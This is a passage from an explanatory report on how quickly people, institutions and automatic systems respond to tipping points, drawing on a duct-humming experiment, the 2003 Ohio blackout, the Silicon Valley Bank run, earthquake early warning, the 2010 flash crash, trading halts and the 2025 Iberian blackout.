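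| Voltage rise per second | Alarm | Automatic response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 millivolts | Before the threshold | Hold the voltage | Prevented humming |
| 30 millivolts | After the threshold | Hold the voltage | Failed |
| 30 millivolts | After the threshold | Cut it to 1.96 volts | Prevented humming in 76 of 100 trials |
| 80 millivolts | After the threshold | Cut it to 1.96 volts | Prevented humming in 6 of 100 trials |
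| 80 millivolts | After the threshold | Cut it below 1.95 volts | Humming began, then stopped |

Holding the voltage failed at the higher speed because the duct was already past its threshold, so the humming grew anyway. Stopping the rise of λ fails in the table above for the same reason. Cutting the voltage to 1.96 volts worked only if the duct was still quiet enough, because a duct that is already humming keeps humming at that voltage.

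The alarm voltages give a rough estimate of the point of no return. At 30 millivolts per second, the cut worked when the alarm came at 2.37 volts or less, up to about 6.3 seconds after the crossing, and failed when it came at 2.39 volts or more, from about 7 seconds. At 80 millivolts per second, it worked up to about 4 seconds after the crossing and failed from about 4.5 seconds. These times are approximate because the threshold varied slightly between runs.

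The power supply changed the voltage within 20 milliseconds, and the computer evaluated the sound in far less time than that, so faster equipment would have saved almost no time after the alarm. The failures happened because the alarm came too late, and an earlier alarm would have needed an indicator that reacts sooner without giving more false alarms. A human operator would have done much worse, because at 30 millivolts per second the earliest alarms came about 4.3 seconds after the crossing, leaving two or three seconds at most to act.

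Radhakrishnan and colleagues worked with a simple duct, one sensor and precise control of the voltage, so their success rates are a poor guide to larger systems. The duct's threshold is also not a fold, and the inverse-square law doesn't apply to it directly. But in both the experiment and the equation, a faster change takes conditions further past the threshold before the system tips, and leaves less time to bring them back.

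Cutting the voltage below 1.95 volts stopped the humming even after the duct had tipped, because the humming can't sustain itself below that voltage. But acting this late means a period of humming and a deeper cut in power than acting before the duct tips. Shutting down and restarting a gas turbine would be expensive. In a rocket engine, the vibrations can damage the structure or the electronics, so stopping them afterwards may not save the mission.

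## How long do people and institutions take to respond?

A computer that monitors a heated duct can respond to an alarm within milliseconds. When people have to respond, the response time consists of noticing the warning, working out what it means, getting authority to act, coordinating with others and carrying out the action. In the lead-time inequality, noticing takes τ_notice, the next three steps make up the decision delay τ_dec, and carrying out the action takes τ_act plus τ_work.

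Pressing a button when an expected light comes on takes about a fifth of a second. Recognising a complex situation takes longer. A chess grandmaster, for example, needs 650 milliseconds to see a checkmate. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault usually takes minutes, even for trained staff. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event at 100% after one minute, 10% after ten minutes, 1% after 20 and 0.1% after 30. These figures rest largely on expert judgement and assume that alarms signal the event.

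Authority and coordination are harder to study in a laboratory, but investigators have reconstructed two cases in detail. People had about an hour and a half to respond in one case and more than a year in the other.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio left tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada without electricity. When a power line fails, its current shifts at once to the remaining lines, which may then fail too. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs what happened in the control room of FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron.

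| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are low but within limits | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working, and the operators don't realise it |
| 14:27 | A major line touches a tree, switches off and reconnects | AEP, a neighbouring utility, calls five minutes later. FirstEnergy has seen no alarm and reports no problem |
| 15:05 | Another major line touches a tree and fails | Neither FirstEnergy nor its regional coordinator notices |
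| 15:32 | A second major line fails | The coordinator calls at 15:36 to warn of an overload if this line fails, unaware that it already has |
| 15:41 | A third major line fails, and smaller lines have begun to fail | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 15:45 | More smaller lines fail | The shift supervisor tells a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
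| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis-Star line switches off, and the cascade begins | |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have shut down | |

The cascade began 112 minutes after FirstEnergy's alarm software failed, and the operators took 88 of those minutes to recognise the failure. The software had no alarm to show that its alarms had failed, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. When callers reported trouble, the operators checked their screens, saw nothing wrong and discounted the calls.

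Other people in the company could have told the operators earlier. By 14:54 both servers that ran the alarms had failed, and each had automatically paged the computer staff. The staff restarted one server at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem, but didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. The operators also rarely shared with each other what callers told them. Some sat across the hall from the others, and they kept separate handwritten logs.

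The regional coordinator, Midwest ISO (MISO), should have provided a second check. But one of its analysts had turned off a monitoring program's automatic runs to fix a fault, forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch. The program was not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

Coordination between companies also took time. At 15:35 AEP asked its own coordinator, PJM, to reduce power transfers by 350 megawatts (MW) to relieve the line that was about to fail. Most such requests are for 25 to 50 MW, so operators were still checking why AEP needed so much when the line failed six minutes after the request. A faster answer would not have helped, because these reductions usually take 30 to 60 minutes to take effect and the line was mainly supplying local customers, whom the reduction would not have affected.

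### When was the last chance to act?

By about 15:46, the only measure that might still have worked was load shedding, in which operators cut off some customers to protect the rest. In the investigators' simulations, shedding 500 to 1,000 MW before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis-Star line in service, but just before the line switched off, operators would have had to shed 1,500 MW.

The Task Force warns that by 15:46 even a large cut in load might have made no difference, but it also concludes that shedding 1,500 MW at any time before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. The cut had to take effect before that later time, so somebody would have had to order it earlier.

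How much earlier the point of no return came depends on the equipment for disconnecting customers. FirstEnergy could do this remotely in only a few places, and elsewhere it had to send people out to operate switches. If that had taken half an hour (an invented figure), the point of no return would have been about 15:36, nine minutes before the supervisor spoke to the manager. With remote switches throughout the area, it could have been after 16:00.

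At 15:46 FirstEnergy's operators knew that their computers were failing and that at least one major line was out. The Perry nuclear plant had just made its third call, saying it was close to shutting down. But the operators did not know how overloaded the remaining lines were, and they still doubted that the trouble was on their own system. When PJM called at 15:56 to say that Sammis-Star was over its emergency limit, FirstEnergy could not confirm it. FirstEnergy's limit for the line was 22% higher than the one its neighbours used, which may have added to the confusion. One operator concluded that the trouble was on AEP's system, saying, "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

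National rules gave the operators the authority and the responsibility to shed load without asking permission. The same rules covered MISO's staff, but the Task Force found that MISO lacked clear authority and a full view of FirstEnergy's grid.

Once the Sammis-Star line had switched off, nobody could have intervened in time. The next major line failed three minutes later, and after that the failures came so quickly that the cascade was over by 16:13. It lasted seven minutes, and Swain and Guttmann estimate that even after ten minutes, one crew in ten would still be diagnosing the fault.

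### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the investors who fund them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its clients deposited the money they had raised, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the market value of those bonds fell. According to the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2023), the bank's unrealised losses grew from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later.

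Uninsured deposits made up 94% of the bank's total, compared with 41% at similar banks. Uninsured depositors who fear a failure have a strong reason to withdraw before others do. Each withdrawal leaves the bank with less to pay the rest, which gives them more reason to withdraw, so a worrying announcement can start a run.

Supervisors had recorded many of these weaknesses. In November 2021 they issued six findings on how the bank managed its liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals, and in May 2022 three more on its governance and risk management. In August they lowered its ratings for the first time since at least 2017, and in November they issued a finding on interest-rate risk. On 14 February 2023, the Fed's Board was briefed on SVB as an example of a large bank with serious risks. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers, according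 to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review.

On 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. The next day, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and they asked for another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
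| Liquidity examination, from start to report | 78 days |
| Governance examination, from start to report | 78 days |
| Ratings letter, from start to issue | 344 days |
| Draft agreement requiring the bank to fix its problems | More than seven months, and unfinished when the bank failed |
| Run, from the bank's announcement to its closure | Less than two days |

In the bank runs of 2008, Wachovia lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days and Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days. SVB lost roughly 35 times as much per day as either. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* attributes the speed to social media and to a close network of investors and companies that withdrew their money together. A supervisor who expected a run like those of 2008 would have counted on having a week or more to respond after it started.

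Unlike the operators in Ohio, SVB's supervisors had found much of the problem long before the bank failed, although they underestimated how serious it was. They spent most of that time gathering more evidence and reaching agreement. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB, could change the bank's ratings itself, but its staff sought agreement from the Board's staff first. Formal or informal enforcement against a bank of this size needed approval from Washington. A recent satisfactory rating also delayed action. When examiners found serious liquidity problems in late 2021, staff questioned whether they could reasonably change that rating after only a few months.

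The reasons for the delay remain in dispute. The Federal Reserve partly blames a policy shift after 2018 that left staff feeling they needed more proof before acting. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the inspector general did not blame a less assertive culture. The firm also describes the Fed's review as essentially a self-assessment by its supervisory staff. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, commissioned another review. In October 2026, she said that supervisors knew of the major vulnerabilities at least nine months before the failure (EconoTimes, *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*). Some observers doubt that her review is free of politics (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

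### Were the warnings clear at the time?

In both cases the slow phase was visible, and someone had seen much of it. But warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and a fair judgement has to account for how often similar signs lead to nothing.

Operators in Ohio had often seen similar warning signs before the 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy's operators described the low voltages that day as typical for a warm summer day. In the summer of 2002, a transformer that fed the area was severely overloaded on eleven days, and no blackout followed. The alarm software had also failed before. Around 15:00 on the day of the blackout, MISO's software listed several hundred potential limit violations across its region, only some of them on FirstEnergy's grid.

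The investigators also simulated the grid as it was just before the first major line failed at 15:05. They tested more than 800 possible failures, and none would have pushed a line or a voltage beyond its limit. An operator who shed 1,500 MW at that point would have cut off about 22% of the Cleveland-Akron area's peak load to prevent a cascade that standard tests gave no indication of.

The operators' actions after 15:05 can be judged without hindsight. Whether or not they foresaw a blackout, grid rules required them to keep the system able to survive the loss of any single line or power plant, and to restore that ability within 30 minutes if they lost it. The failure at 15:05 left FirstEnergy's system unable to survive such a loss. Its operators had software that could have shown this, but they did not check it. The 30 minutes ran out at about 15:35, half an hour before the cascade.

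SVB looked healthy by several common measures. On 1 March 2023, 12 stock analysts rated its shares "buy", 11 "hold" and one "sell". Credit rating agencies had a generally stable outlook. The bank's main capital ratio was 12%, compared with 10% at its peers, so a supervisor who judged banks' fragility by capital would have ranked SVB among the safer ones. The ratio was misleading because it left out losses on bonds that the bank had not yet sold. Some investors were less confident, and bets against the shares had been rising since April 2022.

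SVB's 31 open findings are also a weaker warning than they seem. If that was three times as many as its peers had, a typical peer had about ten and did not fail. To judge how strong a warning 31 findings are, researchers would need to know how many banks with a similar number survived.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general looked for common themes in 35 bank failures between 2009 and 2011. Examiners had often seen the main risks but acted too late, according to a Federal Reserve passage quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. The review covered only banks that failed, so it can't show how often examiners were right to wait.

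As in Ohio, though, existing rules called for action on one warning. From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. The Federal Reserve concluded that this shortfall breached a regulation and that supervisors should have demanded immediate correction. Instead, they accepted the bank's description of it as an operational matter.

### What shortens the delay?

These investigations can identify delays but not measure how much time a remedy would have saved. A 1994 episode in Cleveland offers a rough comparison. That June, with three generators out for maintenance and voltages falling, one of FirstEnergy's predecessors avoided a collapse by shedding load in the city. Operators in the area followed stricter voltage limits until around 1998.

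The limit determines when an operator must stop interpreting and act. Another predecessor of FirstEnergy had required at least 95% of normal voltage in ordinary operation, but by 2003 the minimum was 90%. At the Star substation, south of Cleveland, voltage was 95.9% after the first major line failed. In the simulations it was 91.7% shortly before the third line failed, and 90.8% just before the cascade. A 95% limit would have required action between 15:05 and 15:41, but voltage at Star never fell to 90%. However, a stricter limit would cause more false alarms, and the Task Force cautions that voltage alone is a poor guide to how close a grid is to collapse.

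Rehearsal could shorten the time needed for both diagnosis and action. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job, had never faced a major disturbance and had no simulator training for emergencies. Their national certification covered little about emergencies. A simulator could have let them practise recognising a failed alarm system, which is hard to learn on normal days because a screen without alarms usually means nothing is wrong. Neither investigation measured how much faster trained operators would have responded.

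Standing facilities save the time needed to negotiate help during a crisis. The Fed's discount window, for example, lends to banks that pledge bonds or other assets as collateral. A bank has to prepare the collateral and paperwork in advance. SVB had not prepared adequately, and in 2022 it did not test its ability to borrow. The Federal Reserve believes better preparation probably would not have saved the bank but could have made its closure more orderly.

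Delegating authority helps only if people use it. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to shed load but did not understand their situation, and the San Francisco Fed's supervisors could have lowered SVB's rating but waited for agreement. A numerical requirement leaves less to agree on. Under the rules that applied before 2019, SVB would have fallen about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023, and it would have had to respond. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that SVB might also have limited its growth to avoid those rules. Stricter requirements impose costs on banks that would never have failed, and requiring more evidence before supervisors act protects banks from mistaken penalties.

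Some delays remain even when everyone agrees on what to do. A utility without remote switches has to send a crew to the substation, which takes time. A bank can sell bonds quickly, but selling turns unrealised losses into realised ones and shows depositors how large they are.

Waiting can also make the remedy dangerous. By the time FirstEnergy's staff discussed a full restart of the computer system, the grid was so precarious that they decided not to risk having even less information during the restart. SVB's announcement of 8 March, an attempt to repair its finances, set off the run. At the end of 2021, when the bank's unrealised losses were less than a tenth as large, the same repair would have given depositors much less reason to leave.

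## What can automatic responses achieve, and how do they fail?

An automatic response avoids the delay in noticing a failure, which slowed Ohio's grid operators, and the delay in deciding what to do about it, which slowed Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors. A machine acts as soon as a preset condition is met, so τ_notice and τ_dec shrink to milliseconds and only τ_act and τ_work remain. People still decide, but in advance, when they choose what the machine measures, at what level it acts and what it does. The machine applies those choices even in situations they didn't foresee.

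### Seconds of warning before an earthquake

Earthquakes are the simplest case, because no response can change the earthquake. An earthquake sends out weak, fast waves (P waves), followed by slower ones (S waves) that usually cause the strong shaking. Sensors near the source detect the P waves, and a computer sends an alert that travels far faster than either kind of wave. S waves move at about 3.5 kilometres per second, so they take nearly 19 seconds to reach a town 65 kilometres away.

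Only part of that time is available for a warning. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) calculates the longest warning physics allows. It assumes a system that always has an earthquake's location and current size, and sends alerts without delay. Even this system has to wait, because a large earthquake starts like a small one and grows as the rupture spreads along the fault. A rupture that is still speeding up will usually last at least twice as long as it has so far, so the system can estimate a minimum final size about halfway through.

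How long a user waits for a warning depends on how much shaking they want to be warned about. Minson and colleagues measured shaking as a percentage of g, the acceleration due to gravity, where 2% is light and 20% is very strong. An earthquake must reach about magnitude 6.7 to cause 2% shaking 100 kilometres away, and the system could establish this after 4 seconds. The S waves take almost 29 seconds to arrive, which leaves about 25 seconds of warning. To cause 10% shaking 65 kilometres away, the earthquake must reach magnitude 8. Establishing that takes about 18 seconds, so the warning comes less than a second before the S waves.

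The table gives their results for San Francisco in a favourable case, a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts far away, off the coast of northern California, and ruptures towards the city.

| Expected shaking | Alert goes out after | Warning before shaking of that strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of g | 20 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 5% of g | 38 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 10% of g | 54 seconds | 19 seconds |
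| 20% of g | 67 seconds | 8 seconds |

A user who is worried only about 20% shaking can act on the 2% alert. The strong shaking arrives about 75 seconds after the earthquake starts, so this user has about 55 seconds instead of 8. But after 20 seconds the earthquake has only reached magnitude 7 and will probably stop before it gets near the city, so most alerts at this level would be false alarms for this user.

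Train operators can accept this, because if the shaking never comes, the train speeds up again and the passengers arrive a little late. Suppose the alert takes two seconds to arrive and the train then brakes automatically at a moderate 0.7 metres per second squared. Before the strong shaking arrives, the train loses about 130 km/h with the 2% alert and about 15 km/h with the 20% alert.

People need time to react as well. In an example from Minson and colleagues, a user needs three seconds to act and the system needs two seconds to detect the earthquake and send the alert, so any warning shorter than five seconds is useless. With a few more seconds, people can take cover, put down a saw or a container of chemicals, or step back from warehouse shelves, as USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning* suggests. An airport can stop take-offs and landings. Emptying a large building takes minutes, so a warning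 of a few seconds is too short for that.

Real systems' predictions of shaking are also often off by a factor of two. Minson and colleagues found in 2019 that users who can tolerate false alarms do best to set the alert level far below the shaking that causes damage. Google's researchers reported in 2025 on a system that uses Android phones as sensors. Among users who gave feedback, 36% said the alert came before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% after it.

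### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

In a market, an automatic response changes the prices and orders that other machines respond to. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved several such responses, including one that made the fall worse and one that may have ended it. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the main investigation that September (listed in CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*).

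At 2:32 pm, on a day when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

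A simplified calculation shows how strong this loop can be. If each contract that the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, that contract adds k trades to the volume, and the program responds by selling 0.09k more contracts. Once k exceeds about 11, the program's sales keep growing even if nobody else trades. If k is about 5.5, the loop roughly doubles the sales that other people's trading would have caused.

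By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, according to the investigators' account quoted in *The Flash Crash*. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, while those who wanted to increase them bought only 50,000. Short-term traders did not want to hold the difference for long. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing orders to buy fell below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

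At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's "stop logic" paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Many traders leave stop orders, instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the next stop order, so the sales can cascade. The stop logic pauses trading when executing these orders would move the price too far at once.

After the pause, selling eased and buyers returned. The E-mini began to recover, followed by SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index. The gap between the best buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, according to FIA's *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee*. Prices recovered even though the original sell program kept running until 2:51.

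CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, argues that the five-second pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and that the new orders led to the rally. The timing supports this, since the fall ended at the pause, almost to the second. It also shows that a halt can work without giving a committee, or even most people, time to reconsider, because five seconds is a long time for trading software.

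But there was only one such pause that day, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The E-mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes, which might have attracted buyers anyway. CME Group also has an interest in defending its own safeguard.

Trading in individual shares became more disorderly around the time the E-mini recovered. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically after the sudden fall so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Daly writes in *The Telltale Trade* that traders stepped back from shares and funds when their prices no longer matched the E-mini's. Firms that usually fill small investors' orders in-house sent some of those orders to the exchanges, which added to the selling there.

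In some shares, the only offers to buy were "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as one cent that nobody expects to trade at. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. The five-second pause had applied only to the futures, and it couldn't bring back buyers who had left other markets.

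### Price bands and market-wide halts

US regulators and exchanges then introduced price bands for individual shares, which apply on every exchange. The band extends above and below the share's average price over the last five minutes, by 5% for most large companies and 10% for most others. The bands are wider for very cheap shares and for many shares near the end of the day. Nobody can trade outside the band, so a $40 share can't trade at one cent. If the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes. The same happens if the best offer to buy rises to the top.

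A separate rule halts all US share trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, but neither halt applies from 3:25 pm onwards. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. Regulators introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, when the Dow Jones fell 23% in a day, according to Bloomberg's *Circuit Breakers*. On 6 May 2010 the rule still required a 10% fall in the Dow, and the Dow fell by less than that. The S&P 500 fell more than 8% at its lowest, so the current rule would have halted trading.

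The price bands had a severe test on 24 August 2015. Shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in Asia, and the S&P 500 fell about 5%, not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. Bourgaize Murray's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday* cites an early report that more than 1,200 shares and funds paused. The SEC later counted 1,278 pauses, but in only 471 shares and funds, many of which paused repeatedly.

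Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares themselves. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, traders buy the fund and sell the shares until the prices match. That morning some of the shares had not opened or were paused, so traders couldn't tell what the baskets were worth, and many stopped trading the funds. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. A trading pause in a fund also stopped the buyers who might have corrected its price.

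Bourgaize Murray quotes a view that the pauses did little to stop the steep fall. Their effect is hard to judge because exchanges pause the shares already falling fastest. A fair test would compare paused shares with shares that fell as fast but stopped just short of the band. The bands did limit how far a price could move between pauses, which is one of their purposes.

### Selling before the halt

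A halt can also affect prices before it happens. Traders know the threshold, and those who fear being unable to sell during a halt have a reason to sell just before it. If enough traders do this, they push the price to the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, described by MIT Sloan) models a market in which some investors are more optimistic than others and borrow money to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can sell a little at a time as prices fall so that they never owe more than they own, but they can't do this when a circuit breaker halts trading.

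Suppose an optimist has $100 in shares and $50 of debt. If the price is 60% lower when trading resumes, the shares are worth $40 and the optimist can't repay the lender. The only way to rule this out is to sell $50 of shares and repay the debt before the halt. When all the optimists do this, they have to sell to pessimists, who will pay only a lower price. Other investors foresee this fall, so prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, and the halt becomes more likely than it would be if nobody anticipated it.

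The model assumes a halt that lasts for the rest of the trading day, so it overstates the pressure to sell before a 15-minute pause. The effect should also be weaker where few investors trade with borrowed money.

The trading halts China introduced in January 2016 appear to be an example. The rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days. On 7 January, the fall reached 7% within about two minutes of trading resuming after the 15-minute halt. Regulators abolished the rule.

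The narrow gap between the thresholds probably increased the selling. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day, whereas the first two US thresholds are six points apart. But a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders also gave investors reasons to sell Chinese shares that week. Without a similar week under different rules, nobody can say how much of the selling came from the halts.

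CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) supports trading halts as a last resort, but acknowledges that they disrupt trading and keep prices from adjusting promptly to real news. Defenders of halts can point to March 2020, when the 7% rule halted US trading on four days as the pandemic spread. None of those falls reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

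That working group reviewed rules that its own members operate or trade under. In MIT Sloan's article, Chen asks whether the market needed to be paused so often during a major shock to the economy itself. A halt is most useful when prices fall because buyers are temporarily absent, as in the E-mini in 2010. When prices fall because companies are worth less, a halt only postpones the fall, and the machine that applies the rule can't detect why prices are falling.

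### Load shedding and protective relays

Power grids need automatic responses because electricity supply and demand must match from moment to moment. European generators turn in step at a frequency of 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz (Hz). If some of them fail, the others give up some of their stored rotational energy to cover the gap, and slow down. At first, the frequency falls at a rate of

f0 · p / (2H)

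Here f0 is the normal frequency and p is the share of supply that is missing. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds the machines could deliver their full output from stored energy alone. If H is 4 seconds and a tenth of the supply disappears, the frequency falls from 50 Hz at 0.625 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds.

Power plants disconnect to avoid damage when the grid's frequency falls too low, which makes the power shortage worse. Automatic load shedding breaks this loop by cutting off groups of customers. In continental Europe, it starts at about 49 Hz and disconnects more customers at each lower step, down to about 48 Hz.

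Britain's automatic response worked on 9 August 2019, after a large wind farm and a gas power station lost output at almost the same time. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that more than a million customers lost power for nearly an hour, but the rest of the country kept its supply.

A protective relay monitors a line, transformer or generator and disconnects it when the current, voltage or frequency leaves a safe range, either at once or after a preset delay. This prevents damage that could take months to repair, but the rest of the grid then has to do without that equipment, as happened when overloaded lines disconnected in Ohio in 2003.

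### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power within half a minute on 28 April 2025. The official investigation by a panel of 49 experts found that the cascade spread through high voltage, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.)

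Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. When a long line carries little power, it supplies more reactive power than it absorbs.

Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Large plants cut their output by some 500 megawatts (MW) in less than a minute, just as the voltage was rising. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that the grid lost about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption as a result, if the proportion was about a fifth.

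Operators had unintentionally helped to raise the voltage. In the half hour before the blackout, power on the European grid had oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France stopped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. These measures also left lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits.

The table combines ENTSO-E's times with the more precise ones in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

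| Time | Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise | Some small solar systems probably disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada stop supplying 355 MW | An overvoltage relay disconnects their transformer |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz stop supplying 727 MW | The plants disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces stop supplying 928 MW | The plants disconnect, some through overvoltage relays |
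| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal fall out of step with Europe | Load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20.5 | Spain loses its link to Morocco | A low-frequency relay disconnects it |
| 12:33:21.5 | Spain loses its alternating-current lines to France | Relays disconnect them because the grids are out of step |
| 12:33:24 | Spain loses its direct-current link to France | The link disconnects |

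The panel could not establish the cause of every disconnection, but it concluded that overvoltage drove the cascade. The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars. When they disconnected, the voltage rose at other plants, whose relays disconnected them too. The system lost its last link to France 27 seconds after the Granada plants disconnected. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) places the final collapse to zero in the 12 seconds after 12:33:18.

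Load shedding worked as designed. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* describes how it disconnected customers as the frequency dropped to 48 Hz. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says that its defence systems worked as planned but can't contain this kind of incident. The plans were designed for a shortage of power. By then there was one, but high voltage had caused it, and disconnecting customers did nothing to lower the voltage.

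Load shedding may even have raised the voltage, because the lines that supplied the disconnected customers suddenly carried less power and so absorbed less reactive power. Spanish investigators considered this a possible contribution, according to Enlit. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that load-shedding schemes often disconnect homes with rooftop solar panels, which removes some of the supply the schemes are meant to preserve.

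More inertia slows the fall in frequency, but it would not have helped either. When the panel simulated the blackout with much more inertia, Spain's grid still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe's.

Spain's grid had shunt reactors, coils that can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and reconnecting them required decisions and manual switching. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only automatic equipment, such as generators or converters that adjust their reactive power to the voltage, could have acted in time. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) lists these among the grid's automatic controls, but renewable plants in Spain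 didn't have to control voltage this way, and several conventional power stations provided less voltage control than the rules required.

According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had already identified the problem with renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve new requirements.

Some relays also disconnected plants too readily. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to reach 435 kV at times, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left a margin of at most 5 kV. Some relays had lower settings than the rules allowed, and some acted without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The relay at Granada measured voltage on the lower-voltage side of a transformer. The voltage on the main grid was still 417.9 kV, so an operator watching it would have seen no violation.

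Even Europe's scale for classifying incidents would not have included the overvoltage. According to the panel's final report (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but the scale covers only violations longer than 30 seconds.

One automatic response did succeed. Relays cut the lines to France, which kept the disturbance from spreading deeper into Europe, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. France lost about 7 MW of demand, and one nuclear plant disconnected. The cut left Spain and Portugal without help from their neighbours, but the Iberian and French grids were already out of step, and staying connected could have damaged equipment on both sides.

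### Common failures

Load shedding in Spain and the sell program of 2010 both responded to the wrong variable. Load shedding responded to frequency, which is a good measure of a power shortage but a poor one of excess voltage. The sell program followed trading volume. A large seller might do this because volume usually shows how much a market can absorb, but on 6 May much of it came from short-term traders trading the same contracts among themselves. A price limit would have stopped the program, but might have left the fund with contracts it wanted to sell. For grids, the Expert Panel recommends defence plans that also detect rapid voltage changes, and reactors that switch on automatically.

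A response can also measure the right variable but act in only one part of a connected system. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism that slowed trading in a share when its price moved quickly. Other exchanges didn't, so traders could send their orders there, where there might be few buyers. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators' early findings suggested this made the disruption worse, and that the SEC's chair blamed the exchanges' differing rules. Today's price bands avoid this problem by applying on all US exchanges. They still apply to each share and fund separately, so in 2015 a pause in some shares could disturb the funds that held them.

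Automatic responses are sometimes meant to act on only one part of a system, as when relays separated Spain's power grid from France's. The separation worked because a disturbance on one side could no longer reach the other. In 2010, however, sellers could still go to another exchange.

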